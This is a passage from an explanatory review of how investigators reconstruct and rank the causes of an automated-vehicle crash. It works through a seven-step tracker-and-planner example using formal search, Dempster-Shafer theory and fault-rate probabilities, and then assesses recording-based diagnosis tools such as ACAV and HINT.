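The brake sensor shows no braking in steps 6 and 7. Brakes act one step after a command, so no command went out in steps 5 and 6, as the network log also shows. Each missing command has two possible causes. Either no command was due, because the tracker had restarted one step earlier, or a command was due and the planner held it back. The answer depends on whether the tracker restarted in step 4 and whether it restarted in step 5. That gives four combinations, and for each one the model allows only one pattern of holds:

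| Explanation | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: one hold, no restart | Track settles | Command due, hold begins | Command due, hold continues |
| E2: restart at 4, hold at 6 | Track restarts | Track settles, no command due | Command due, hold begins |
| E3: hold at 5, restart at 5 | Track settles | Command due, hold begins, track restarts | No command due, hold continues |
| E4: restarts at 4 and 5 | Track restarts | Track restarts again, no command due | Track settles, no command due |

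A program would report 22 runs. The other 18 are versions of these four with an extra restart in step 6 or 7, an extra hold from step 7, or both. We can leave them out because the extra faults could only affect commands from step 7 onwards, too late for the brakes to act before the impact.

The three explanations that the engineers wrote down all fail:

| Explanation | What rules it out |
|---|---|
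| The car never saw the person | The perception log, which has an object in steps 3 to 7 |
| The brakes failed | The network log, which has no command in steps 1 to 6 for the brakes to ignore |
| Nothing was faulty | The network log in step 5 and the brake sensor in step 6, either of which is enough |

The model includes neither a blind perception module nor broken brakes, so an engineer can make the first two tests fair by adding both faults and running the search again. The same two logs still rule out both explanations, so these rejections don't depend on the model's short list of faults. However, the larger model also allows runs in which the brakes were broken but no command arrived in time to test them, so the logs show only that the brakes didn't ignore a command, not that they worked.

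The explanation that nothing was faulty fails because, without a restart or a hold, a command would have gone out in step 5 and the brakes would have acted in step 6.

All four surviving explanations include at least one fault, so something must have gone wrong between detection and command. But E1 has no restart and E4 has no hold, so the evidence proves neither a tracker fault nor a planner fault. E3 is E1 plus a restart that doesn't affect the braking, but choosing among the four requires a separate method.

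The lost planner log would have shown a hold from step 5, a hold from step 6 or no hold before step 7. That would have been enough to identify E2 or E4, but not to distinguish E1 from E3. A track number for each object in the perception log would have distinguished all four explanations, because they differ in when the tracker restarted. The engineers would have had to decide before the crash to record this extra number.

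### What it means when nothing fits

When a claim has no backtrace, Mokhov first suspects that a component failed or a witness lied. The seven-step crash is a useful test of this interpretation.

Suppose the manufacturer claims that nothing was faulty. The claim has no backtrace, so by Mokhov's reading a component is to blame. That conclusion is correct in this model, but it depends on the model's assumption that a track counts as settled from its second consecutive step. If the real tracker needs four steps, the track settles in step 6 and the command is due in step 7, which the network log doesn't cover. A fault-free run then fits every log. If the documentation gives the wrong number of steps, investigators could blame a tracker that worked as its engineers built it to.

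An error in the evidence can have the same effect. Suppose the brake sensor had shown braking in step 7. The model would then require a command in step 6, but the network log has none, so no possible run fits the evidence, even before anyone makes a claim. The conflict therefore doesn't show that anyone lied, and perhaps no component failed to do its job. The network log's clock might be one step ahead, so that its entry for step 6 describes step 5 and the real step 6 is missing. A single tracker restart in step 4 would then explain all the records. Alternatively, the car might have a separate emergency braking system that the engineers left out of the model.

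A missing source may leave too many runs but can't leave none, because each observation sequence can only remove runs. Mokhov's suggestion that the investigators may lack evidence therefore doesn't quite work. The danger is recording a gap as if it were an observation. Suppose an investigator wrote the lost planner log as `(no hold, 7, 0)` instead of `$`. Of the four explanations, only E4 would survive, and the investigator would blame the tracker because of an unreadable file. If E1 were true, an engineer who said that the tracker never restarted would be right, yet the program would find no backtrace for the claim.

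Somebody may also have altered the logs. Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh (2026) warn in *Reasoning about artefact tampering* that unrecognised tampering can lead an investigation to wrong findings, and note that few formal models of event reconstruction explicitly consider tampering.

Mokhov can therefore infer a fault or a lie only if the model is right and the investigators have encoded the evidence correctly. Gladyshev's wording, that the evidence contradicts the model, is more accurate because it leaves open which is wrong. This would matter in court, where Gruber notes that defence lawyers might challenge the model itself, since the results are only as accurate as the model.

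### State explosion

The seven-step model is small enough to search by hand, but a realistic one soon becomes too large even for a computer, because the number of states multiplies with every variable added. This problem is called state explosion.

The printer with two users and two slots has 25 states. With ten users and ten slots, each slot has 21 possible contents, so the printer has about 17 trillion states. Gruber adds that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of states, even counting only runs that never repeat a state. Gladyshev acknowledged that a brute-force search was infeasible for many real systems.

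Traffic produces far more states. Suppose a model includes 20 other road users and describes each very roughly, with 1,000 possible combinations of position and speed. The model then has 10⁶⁰ states before it includes any of the car's software.

Mokhov proposes solving this with demand-driven evaluation, in which the program computes a value only when another part of the calculation needs it. To test Alice's claim, the program would start from the claim and compute only the states that could have led to the final one. It can also share the work among many computers, whereas the thesis describes the Lisp version as highly sequential.

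This probably helps less than it seems to, because Gladyshev's backward search already ignores states that can't lead to the final one, and an investigator who wants every run that fits needs most of the remaining values. Adding computers doesn't change how fast the problem grows. Ten more yes-or-no variables multiply the number of states by 1,024, which would take about a thousand times as many machines to search in the same time. The thesis mentions scalability studies of the platform that runs Forensic Lucid, but its own forensic cases are small.

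Later work hasn't shown that demand-driven evaluation solves the problem. Gruber's review of formal event reconstruction discusses other remedies, mainly symbolic model checkers, which describe large sets of states with formulas instead of listing them. Gruber's experiments with one of these, NuSMV, reached a limit of 2¹⁰²⁴ states, which corresponds to 1,024 yes-or-no variables, or 32 numbers of 32 bits each. A planned trajectory with eleven points, each with two coordinates and a speed, would take 33 such numbers. Gruber concludes that there is at present "no actual escape from the state explosion problem".

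In 2026, Neale and colleagues still described formal reconstruction as impractical for real cases because there are too many states and people have to build faithful models by hand. They instead reasoned inductively from the typical traces that tampering leaves.

Hornung and Gruber (2026), in *From Clues to Causal Chains*, try to avoid needing a complete model. They treat reconstruction as a planning problem, in which a program looks for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The investigator describes each event by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. A SAT solver, which searches for true and false values that satisfy a formula, then looks for a series of events that accounts for the traces. In their example, an illegal file could have reached a disk from a USB stick, as an email attachment or as a download through the anonymity network Tor.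 Each route has its own precondition, such as an email in the mailbox. So far, they have modelled only simple examples, and they leave open whether the approach offers more insight than existing techniques.

For now, the practical approach is to model only part of the system. James and colleagues thought that any practical use would have to concentrate on "an extremely specific sub-system". The seven-step model does this by covering only the chain from detection to braking. It doesn't include steering, so it can't be used to test the suggestion that the car should have swerved.

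### What researchers have built and tested

Gladyshev and Patel's program was a proof of concept for the printer case. Mokhov's 2009 proposal for vehicles includes no crash or recording. His 2013 thesis aimed to deliver the language's syntax and semantics, a parser and a design for the system that would run it. It tries the language on toy examples, the printer case, the blackmail case and an investigation of MAC spoofing, in which one device on a network is disguised as another by copying its hardware address. The spoofing investigation comes closest to real use because it deals with reports from a working university network, but none of the examples involves a vehicle.

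Researchers haven't filled that gap since. Gruber's tool is public, but its case study reuses the printer example. Soltani and Hosseini-Seno demonstrated their 2019 method, which also uses a model checker, on a simplified file system. Neale and colleagues report that none of 27 published techniques for recognising tampering had a public implementation that practitioners could use. Recent tools for driving software mostly start from the recording and don't use a full system model.

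The tests on computers also provide limited evidence. Adila, Studiawan and Breitinger (2026), in *Forensic event reconstruction with process mining*, point out that Gladyshev and Patel used synthetic data from simple systems, as did James and colleagues. Neither group measured whether the reconstructed events matched what had happened. That comparison isn't possible in the printer case, because Alice and Bob are fictional and the method produces the only account of what happened.

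## When several explanations fit the evidence, which should come first?

Four explanations of the seven-step crash remained after the search. E1 is a single hold by the planner, E4 is two restarts of the tracker, and E2 and E3 each combine one restart with one hold. Engineers can't inspect everything at once, so they have to put the four in order.

In his 2009 proposal for vehicles, Mokhov says that when several explanations agree with the evidence, investigators usually prefer the "longer" one, meaning the one that involves more events and observations, or the one with the higher cumulative credibility weight. He doesn't justify either criterion or say what to do when they favor different explanations.

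### Longer explanations

The best argument for preferring longer explanations is that an explanation covering more of the evidence has passed more tests. One that covers the perception log, the network log and the brake sensor could have failed against any of the three, so its fit is stronger support than the fit of an explanation that covers only the perception log.

People seem to judge explanations this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which Read and Marcus-Newhall gave participants stories containing several events and asked them to rate rival explanations. Participants preferred explanations that covered more of the events, and they also preferred explanations with fewer causes, such as pregnancy rather than three separate causes.

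A "longer" explanation could therefore be one that covers more evidence, which counts in its favour, or one that assumes more events, which normally counts against it. Mokhov's phrase doesn't distinguish between the two. E1 to E4 all fit every surviving log, so they differ in length only in the number of events they assume. E1 assumes one fault and the others assume two, so ranking them longest first puts E2, E3 and E4 in a tie for first place and E1 last.

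The rule does even worse on the full list of 22 runs, which includes the versions with extra late faults. The five longest runs, including E4 with two more restarts in steps 6 and 7, contain four faults each. They would tie for first place because of faults that made no difference to the crash. Anyone could move a favourite explanation up the list by adding faults like these.

*Truth and Knowledge* (2021) separates the quality of an explanation from its likelihood. More detail makes an explanation better but less likely to be true, while "It happened" is very likely to be true but worthless as an explanation. The paper suggests comparing likelihoods only among explanations of similar quality. For a crash, this means first checking that the candidates answer the same question about the same stretch of time. Otherwise "the software made a mistake somewhere" would always be at least as likely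 as E1, because it includes E1. Length can help an investigator notice that an account leaves out evidence, but it is a poor way to choose among accounts that cover all of it.

### Fewest faults

Engineers who troubleshoot circuits usually take the opposite approach. In model-based diagnosis, they compare a device's behaviour with a description of how it should behave, then look for broken parts that would account for the difference. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) states a principle of parsimony, that a diagnosis should blame a minimal set of components. Assuming that these components are faulty and all the others work must be consistent with the description and the observations. If any component in the set is instead assumed to work, that consistency must be lost.

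A set that is minimal in this sense can contain more faults than another minimal set. Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it gets both output digits wrong. A fault in the gate X1 could explain this, and so could faults in X2 and O1 together, or in X2 and A2 together. All three count as diagnoses, because neither pair explains the errors if one gate is dropped from it.

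For the seven-step crash, which explanations remain depends on what counts as a component. If the components are the tracker and the planner, E2 and E3 are eliminated because they involve faults in both, while E1 involves only the planner and E4 only the tracker. If every restart and every hold counts as a separate component, only E3 is eliminated, because it is E1 plus a restart that changes nothing. E1 and E4 remain under both definitions, but counting faults puts E1 ahead because it has one fault and E4 has two.

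The usual reason for preferring explanations with fewer faults is that faults are rare, so coincidences of faults are rarer still. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, calculate the probability of each candidate explanation by multiplying the failure probabilities of the components presumed faulty by the probabilities that the others work. With five components that each fail 1% of the time, any particular single fault has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. Any particular pair of faults is 99 times less probable. So the explanation with the fewest faults is usually the most probable if faults are rare, independent and about equally common.

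The most probable explanation can still be wrong. De Kleer and Williams tested their program on a circuit of three multipliers and two adders, supposing that one multiplier and one adder were faulty in ways that cancelled out at one of the circuit's two outputs. After three measurements, the program assigned a 94% probability to a single fault in the other adder, which was working. The fourth measurement proved that the multiplier was faulty, and the fifth raised the probability of the true pair of faults to 97%. De Kleer and Williams call this an unusual fault, and the program's 94% was reasonable given what it had measured. After a crash, investigators may be unable to take the further measurements needed to correct such an error.

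### Credibility weights

The other half of Mokhov's rule depends on how much investigators trust each source. In *Intensional Cyberforensics*, the belief in a single observation is its weight, and the belief in an observation sequence is the mean of its observations' weights. For an evidential statement, the investigator adds the weights of the sequences that bear on the question.

A mean is an odd way to score a story whose parts must all be true. If four observations have a weight of 1 and a fifth has a weight of 0.1, the story scores 0.82, even though one of its parts is probably false. The thesis also gives a belief of 1 to `$`, the observation that any behaviour satisfies. If investigators give the first six steps of the network log a belief of 0.6, the unobserved stretch at the end, written as `$`, raises the log's score to 0.8, but a gap shouldn't make a log more credible.

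Adding the weights of sequences can also give a total above 1, which can't be a degree of belief. For example, weights of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1.4. The investigator would first have to divide a total of 1 among the sequences.

The thesis also describes operators that use only observations with a weight above one half. These operators can end a sequence early and discard reliable observations that follow an unreliable one. Mokhov recognises the problem and leaves it to the investigator to split such a sequence by hand, or to a program that prepares the logs.

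### Belief, plausibility and independent sources

The weights come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from different sources that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. An investigator distributes a total of 1, called mass, among sets of possibilities. Mass on a set represents evidence that the truth is in that set, without indicating where. The belief in a claim is the total mass on sets in which the claim is true for every possibility. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets in which the claim is true for at least one possibility, which equals 1 minus the belief in the opposite claim.

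Suppose the perception log shows that somebody was in view in step 3, and investigators think the log has a 0.8 chance of being reliable. They assign a mass of 0.8 to "somebody was in view" and the remaining 0.2 to "either somebody or nobody was in view". The belief that somebody was in view is 0.8, and the plausibility is 1. The belief that nobody was in view is 0, not 0.2, because an unreliable log is not evidence that nobody was in view.

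Dempster's rule combines two sources like this:

`m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)`

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses from the two sources, and *K* is the total of the products for which *B* and *C* don't overlap. The rule discards that conflicting share and scales up the rest to total 1.

Now suppose the car also has an emergency-braking unit with its own log. Investigators trust this log at 0.6, and it also shows somebody in view in step 3. Multiplying the masses gives:

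| | Braking unit: in view (0.6) | Braking unit: either (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception log: in view (0.8) | 0.48 on "in view" | 0.32 on "in view" |
| Perception log: either (0.2) | 0.12 on "in view" | 0.08 on "either" |

Nothing conflicts, so the belief that somebody was in view rises to 0.92. The remaining 0.08 is the chance that both logs are unreliable.

That figure is right only if the logs fail independently. *Metaprobability and Dempster-Shafer in Evidential Reasoning* (2013) explains that Dempster's rule applies to distinct bodies of evidence, and two logs fed by the same camera are not distinct. A reflection on the lens could make both logs record a person who wasn't there. In the extreme case, the braking unit's log is reliable only when the perception log is too, so it adds nothing and the belief stays at 0.8. Counting how many analysts agree on a cause has the same problem if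 they all read the same log.

If the braking unit's log instead shows nobody in view, *K* is 0.48. The rule discards that share of the total and scales up the rest, which gives a belief of 0.62 that somebody was in view, with a plausibility of 0.77, and a belief of 0.23 that nobody was.

### When sources conflict

Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy logic, objected that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when sources conflict strongly. In his best-known example, one doctor gives a patient 0.9 for meningitis and 0.1 for a brain tumour, while another gives 0.9 for concussion and 0.1 for a brain tumour. They overlap only on the tumour, where the product of their values is 0.01. The rule discards the other 0.99 and scales the tumour up to 1, so a diagnosis that both doctors thought unlikely becomes certain. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) notes that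 the result in examples like this may not depend on the numbers. If both doctors gave the tumour 0.001 instead of 0.1, it would still be certain.

Researchers have replied in several ways, including by changing where the conflicting 0.99 goes. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares the results. Yager's rule leaves 0.01 on the tumour and puts 0.99 on "any of the three", so the diagnosis remains almost entirely undecided. Dubois and Prade's rule puts 0.81 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.09 on each pair that includes the tumour and 0.01 on the tumour alone.

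Smets left the conflict in place and did not scale up, because he assumed that the true answer might be missing from the list. This seems the most useful response for crash work. A large conflict between logs may mean that one of them is wrong or that the engineers never listed the real cause, and scaling up hides both possibilities.

Another reply is to discount both doctors' reports before combining them, because neither doctor is infallible. Suppose we cut each doctor's masses by a tenth and assign the amount removed to "any of the three". Dempster's rule then gives 0.41 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.13 to the tumour and 0.05 to "any of the three". According to *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, discounting can help but does not fix the rule, because equally reliable sources can still conflict strongly.

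Haenni argued that Zadeh's example itself is misleading, and one of his solutions lets the patient have more than one condition. *DSmT* objects that this changes the problem, since Zadeh's three diagnoses exclude one another. The objection is fair for the medical example, but Haenni's version is closer to a crash, in which the tracker and the planner can both be at fault.

The absurd result comes mostly from each doctor giving exactly 0 to the other's favourite diagnosis, which rules it out completely. Anyone who takes both doctors literally has to conclude that the patient has a tumour. An investigator should therefore not assign a possibility zero mass just because it seems unlikely.

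### Why the weights can't rank E1 to E4

Mokhov wants the software to rank the backtraces from most to least credible. For the seven-step crash, the four explanations would tie, because each fits every surviving log completely and so gets full credit for all of them.

In Dempster-Shafer theory, the mass for the network log goes on the set of all runs that fit that log, and this set contains all four explanations. The sets for the perception log and the brake sensor also contain all four, as does every overlap between the sets. However much the investigators trust the logs, each explanation therefore has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. These values describe the evidence accurately but don't rank the explanations.

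The weights do help when an explanation conflicts with a source. The explanation that nothing was faulty conflicts with both the network log and the brake sensor, so it is impossible if investigators fully trust both. If they trust the network log at 0.9 and the brake sensor at 0.8, and the errors are independent, the explanation can be true only if both sources are unreliable. Its plausibility is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. This calculation shows how much the rejection depends on each source, which a verdict of "true" or "false" does not.

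The printer case in *Intensional Cyberforensics* has the same limit. Mokhov assigns a reliability of 0.9 to the manufacturer's account and 0.5 each to Alice and Bob, but says these numbers alone don't resolve the case.

### Ranking by probability

To rank explanations that all fit the evidence, an investigator needs information from outside the crash about how often each fault happens. In the calculation Gladyshev describes, the investigator lists every possible outcome with its probability, sets the probability to zero for each outcome the evidence rules out, and scales up the others until they total 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence, in the simple case where an outcome either fits the evidence or doesn't.

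Let *r* be the probability that the tracker restarts in any given step from step 4 onwards. Let *h* be the probability that the planner begins a hold when a command is due and no hold is already in progress. If faults are independent, each explanation's weight is the product of the probabilities of what it requires. With *h* at 0.05, three values of *r* give these results:

| Explanation | Requires | Weight | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.3 |
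|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | No restart in steps 4 and 5, hold from step 5 | *h*(1 − *r*)² | 68% | 36% | 18% |
| E2 | Restart in step 4 only, hold from step 6 | *hr*(1 − *r*) | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| E3 | Restart in step 5 only, hold from step 5 | *hr*(1 − *r*) | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| E4 | Restarts in steps 4 and 5 | *r*² | 17% | 45% | 66% |

The percentages are rounded. Versions with extra late faults don't need separate rows because the weight shown for each explanation is the total probability of all its versions.

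When *r* is 0.1, the four weights total 0.0595, so a situation like this would produce logs like these about 6% of the time. Dividing each weight by that total gives the percentages. E1 leads by a wide margin, as it does when we count faults. When *r* is 0.3, two restarts in a row are common enough that E4 leads by almost as much. E4 overtakes E1 when *r* is about 0.18.

No choice of rates puts E2 or E3 first. They rank above E1 only if restarts happen more than half the time, and above E4 only if *h*(1 − *r*) is larger than *r*, which is impossible when restarts happen that often. Yet ranking by length puts both in joint first place.

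Gladyshev notes that in real cases it is difficult to assign probabilities and to make sure the list of outcomes is complete. The percentages in the table assume that one of the four explanations is true. Suppose engineers had left out a fifth cause with a weight of 0.02 that would have produced the same logs. When *r* is 0.1, adding it would give it about a quarter of the total probability and lower E1 from 68% to 51%.

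### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists often report a likelihood ratio rather than the probability of an explanation. The ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds before considering the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after considering it. An expert can therefore describe the strength of the evidence and leave the starting odds to the court.

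E1 and E4 are each specific enough to predict every surviving log with certainty, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the logs give no reason to prefer either. The difference between 68% and 17% comes entirely from prior estimates of how common each fault is.

*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) gives a courtroom example with the same structure. The prosecution says the accused committed a murder alone, and the defence says six unconnected people did it together. The evidence fits both equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1, yet the defence's story is much harder to believe. The paper proposes multiplying the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis like the defence's by a penalty, 1/*F*, and acknowledges that choosing *F* is a judgment. With E1 to E4, the fault rates serve as the penalty. Each extra fault multiplies an explanation's weight by another small number,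 which, unlike *F*, engineers could measure.

Broader claims can have a likelihood ratio other than 1, even in this example. Consider whether the planner began a hold by step 6:

| | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a hold before considering the logs | 9% | 7% |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of a hold | 51 | 7 |
| Probability of a hold given the logs | 83% | 34% |

In the right-hand column, the logs are seven times more probable if there was a hold than if there wasn't, but there probably wasn't one. A report that gave only the ratio could easily mislead a reader into blaming the planner.

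Bayesian reasoning about road crashes is older than automated driving. Gary Davis, a civil engineer at the University of Minnesota, applied it to ordinary collisions in the early 2000s. He started with plausible ranges for unknown quantities such as a car's initial speed, related them through the physics of braking and impact, and narrowed them using evidence such as skid marks. Physics helps a great deal with such crashes because a long skid mark is practically impossible at walking pace, but no comparable law limits how often an automated vehicle's tracker restarts.

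### The decision that the ranking serves

Even with agreed probabilities, "the most probable explanation" can mean several things. Poole and Provan (2013), in *What Is an Optimal Diagnosis?*, show this with a circuit of four gates, *a* to *d*, which should all be open. Current flows if *a* has shorted, or if *b* has shorted along with *c* or *d*. The probability of a short is 1.6% for *a*, 10% for *b* and *d*, and 15% for *c*. Given that current is flowing, the same data support different answers:

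| Question | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Which single fault could explain it? | *a* | The only candidate |
| Which gate is most likely to be faulty? | *b* | 63% |
| Which complete account of all four gates is most likely? | *b* and *c* shorted, *a* and *d* fine | 34% |
| Which sufficient cause is most likely to be present? | *a* | 41% |

Poole and Provan argue that the right question to ask depends on what the diagnosis is for, such as finding out what is wrong, giving people an understandable account or deciding what to fix.

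The seven-step crash has the same ambiguity. When *r* is 0.2, the most probable explanation is E4, in which the planner worked. But E1, E2 and E3 all include a hold and have a combined probability of 55%, so the planner probably did hold back a command. The probability of a restart in step 4 or 5 is 64%. In one of Poole and Provan's examples, fixing a faulty gate gains a dollar and fixing a good one loses a dollar, so any gate that is more likely than not to be faulty is worth fixing. By that standard, engineers should work on both modules, even though the most probable explanation includes a fault only in the tracker.

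An engineer deciding what to repair should therefore add up the probabilities for each module, not just look at the top-ranked explanation. Someone writing an account for the public or a court needs a complete explanation, and should give its probability along with those of its rivals. Counting faults is a reasonable way to choose where to look first when the fault rates are unknown, but not to decide who is to blame, because it favours E1 regardless of how often the tracker restarts.

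### Where the fault rates could come from

De Kleer and Williams take failure rates from the manufacturer or from observation, which works well for a component such as a multiplier that is either broken or not. They also assume that no component's behaviour depends on the passage of time, which excludes faults that come and go, such as restarts and holds. In *Diagnosing Intermittent Faults Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Abreu and van Gemund point out that the rates of such faults are usually not known beforehand. They estimate the rates by choosing the values that make the observations most probable.

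For an automated driving system, the obvious source for these rates is the recordings of other drives. Engineers could find the steps where somebody had just come into view and count how often the tracker restarted. If they found 20 restarts in 200 such steps, the rate would probably lie between 6% and 14%, which would keep E1 ahead of E4 if *h* is 0.05. Estimating the hold rate takes more data because holds are rarer. With *r* at 0.1, E4 moves ahead of E1 if the planner holds back fewer than about 1.2% of due commands, and measuring a rate that small takes thousands of examples.

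The other drives also have to be comparable to the incident. A restart rate measured mostly on cars in plain view would probably be too low for a child stepping out from behind a parked car. An update to the tracker could make older recordings irrelevant.

Independence is harder to check than the rates. Suppose restarts happen in 10% of steps overall, but glare or a half-hidden pedestrian often causes several in a row, so a restart in step 4 raises the chance of another in step 5 to one half. E4's weight is then 0.1 × 0.5 instead of 0.1 × 0.1. E4 rises from 17% to 51%, and E1 falls from 68% to 44%. De Kleer and Williams thought their method could handle dependent faults, but only with a very large amount of data.

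Without such data, investigators can still use personal judgment. Gladyshev describes the view that a probability is a degree of belief, which can be measured by the odds a person would accept in a bet. An engineer's guess about the tracker is better than nothing, but readers may not notice that the ranking depends on it. Reporting the threshold would be clearer. If holds affect 5% of due commands and faults are independent, E1 is more probable than E4 as long as the tracker restarts in fewer than about 18% of steps. Readers with a different estimate of the restart rate can then see whether it changes the ranking. To find out which side of the threshold the real system falls on, investigators would need the operator's recordings from other drives as well as the one that ended in the crash.

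## How well do tools that work from the recording alone find the cause?

Gladyshev's search needs a system model written by hand. Since 2024, researchers have built tools that don't need one. An engineer gives the tool a recording of a crash or other failure, and it returns one or more likely causes. Some of these tools rerun the crash in simulation, but ACAV, HINT and a workflow from the truck maker Volvo use only the recording and whatever code and documents the engineers already have.

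*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* covers work up to February 2025 but includes only 15 papers. Seven describe laboratory work (mostly in simulation), six use real-world data or vehicles, and two analyse records of past bugs. None of the tools could identify the lines of code that caused a failure.

### Checking the plan against what happened next

A recording of a crash also shows what the other road users did in the seconds before it. ACAV, the tool by Sun and colleagues, can therefore take any earlier moment and compare what the software expected with what happened.

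ACAV first shortens the recording. For each 0.08-second frame, it identifies the map features near the car, the road users nearby and the car's current driving decision. It starts a new segment when enough of these change, with changes in the driving decision counting double. It discards any segment in which more than 80% of the frames contain no relevant feature, such as a junction, a crosswalk or a nearby road user. On 110 simulated crashes, this removed 62% of the recorded time before impact and kept 94% of the frames that ACAV's own rules mark as critical. Keeping only the last eight seconds of each recording removed 54% and kept 83%.

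The rules for critical frames come from California's driver handbook and traffic laws. One rule marks a frame as critical if the car decides to overtake at a junction or on a crosswalk. For each critical frame, ACAV draws a station-time graph, with time on the horizontal axis and distance along the car's path on the vertical axis. The car's plan is a curve whose slope is the car's speed. Every other road user is a rectangle showing which stretch of the path it blocks and when. The car yields if the curve passes below a rectangle, goes first if the curve passes above it, and collides with that road user if the curve touches it.

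ACAV draws the rectangles twice, once from the software's predictions and once from later frames of the recording. Then it works through a series of checks:

| What the comparison shows | Event that ACAV reports | Times found in 110 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction marked the other road user as one to ignore | Wrong priority prediction | 26 |
| The curve misses the predicted rectangle but hits the true one | Wrong trajectory prediction | 51 |
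| The curve hits a rectangle after a risky decision, such as overtaking | Improper behavioural planning | 17 |
| The decision was reasonable, but the curve still hits a rectangle | Unsafe motion planning | 67 |
| The plan was free of collisions, but the car departed from it | Vehicle out of control | 103 |

ACAV found at least one of these events in 103 of the 110 crashes, or 93.64%. The other seven were minor scrapes. This figure doesn't measure how often ACAV found the right cause. All the crashes happened in simulated rain or snow, and ACAV reported "out of control" in all 103, so a program that always reported "out of control" would have scored at least as well. Sun and colleagues checked the 103 reports by hand against the recordings, so the events probably took place, but they had no independent record of what caused each crash.

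ACAV's second test used crashes with known causes. The researchers made eight faulty versions of Apollo, two with a fault in prediction and six with a fault in planning, and collected 1,206 crashes. They counted ACAV's answer as right if the event that lasted much longer than the others matched the fault. It was right for 96.44% of the 281 crashes with a prediction fault and 85.73% of the 925 with a planning fault. In 105 of the 142 misses, it still reported events closely related to the fault.

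Choosing the longest-lasting event as the main cause works well for faults that never stop. In the seven-step crash, the planner's hold lasts only two steps, so this method would have chosen a skid instead if the skid had lasted longer.

Using later frames as the truth has two other weaknesses. A prediction counts as wrong whenever the road user did something else, even if nobody could have foreseen it. If a child suddenly runs out from a line of queuing cars, a forecast that she would stay where she was counts as wrong, though the software may have had no reason to expect anything else. The later frames also come from the same recording, so if perception never listed a pedestrian, they would not contain her path. ACAV also has no event type for a perception failure.

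### From the recording to the source code

HINT, the tool by Zheng and colleagues, is designed to find the faulty code as well as the faulty module. It also handles cases where the car breaks a traffic rule or fails to complete a task.

One of its test cases is an old Apollo bug in which the car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle instead of overtaking it. Staying behind was a reasonable response to the prediction module's output, which wrongly forecast that the other vehicle would get in the way. The fault was in a filter inside that module, which has more than 29,000 lines of code. The filter should have discarded only lane changes by vehicles close to the car, but it also discarded other likely paths, and the module then chose a wrong one from those that remained.

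HINT first uses signal temporal logic to find the interval in which the failure shows. It draws the scene from above on a map, and a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text (and in this case images), turns the drawing and the signals into a written description. The language model then proposes explanations that each blame a module, and HINT works through them:

1. It picks the most promising explanation.
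2. It runs a prepared check on the recording, which tests whether the module's output follows from its inputs, fits what later modules did and makes sense on the map.
3. The language model judges whether any mismatch is the source of the failure, an effect of an earlier fault, a reaction to one or a coincidence.
4. HINT discards the explanation or makes it more specific, then repeats the process until the fault is specific enough or no explanations remain.

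After choosing a module, HINT lists the tasks inside it that probably ran during the failure. One agent, a language model working with search tools, reads only the design documents and writes down what a task should do. A second agent reads only the code and writes down what the task does. An agent that saw both might describe the bug as if it were the intended design. HINT compares the two descriptions and gives the task a suspicion score:

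`S = 1/N + (V − 1/N) × R_design × R_code`

*N* is the number of tasks and *V* is the worst mismatch, from 0 to 1. The two *R* values measure how well the documents support the first description and how much of the relevant code the second agent read. With ten tasks, a mismatch of 0.9 and both *R* values at 0.9, the score is 0.75. If the *R* values are 0.4 and 0.5, the same mismatch scores 0.26. HINT drops tasks that score below 0.3, so it would ignore this one. This cutoff prevents false alarms based on guesswork, but it could also discard a real fault in badly documented code.

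Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 injected faults and nine real bugs from Apollo's history. They recreated each real bug by putting an old version of a function back into the latest Apollo and running it in simulation, so the drives weren't real. HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine real bugs. On both sets, it did much better than ACAV and a simpler method that attributes the fault to any module whose output breaks a rule written for that module. Without the written scene description, HINT identified the right module for only three of the nine real bugs.

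Their main measure for the code is Class@5. Apollo's code consists largely of classes, units that group related data and functions. HINT produces a ranked list of suspects, and a case counts as a success if the faulty class is among the first five. An engineer would therefore have to read up to five classes to find the bug, and the measure doesn't test whether HINT explained the failure correctly. The comparison was with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with and without HINT's prepared checks:

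| Faulty class in the top five, starting from the recording | Injected faults (63) | Real bugs (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18 | 5 |
| Claude Code with HINT's checks | 35 | 4 |
| HINT | 42 | 7 |

The 77.8% success rate that Zheng and colleagues highlight for HINT is seven out of nine real bugs. With so few bugs, each one changes the rate by 11 percentage points, and even if the nine were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 94%. HINT's lead over Claude Code is only two bugs. It is less clear how often HINT's first choice is right, because the reported figure for real bugs is four out of nine in one place and two out of nine in another. HINT succeeded on six or seven bugs with each of the four underlying language models tried, so the choice of model made little difference.

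### Keeping the reporter's theory away from the other analysts

Volvo's driverless trucks haul material in mines and similar sites. When something goes wrong, a person often files a short ticket, which may give a time that is several minutes off and a guess about the cause. The recording can run to gigabytes. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes a workflow that uses language models to analyze the ticket and the recording.

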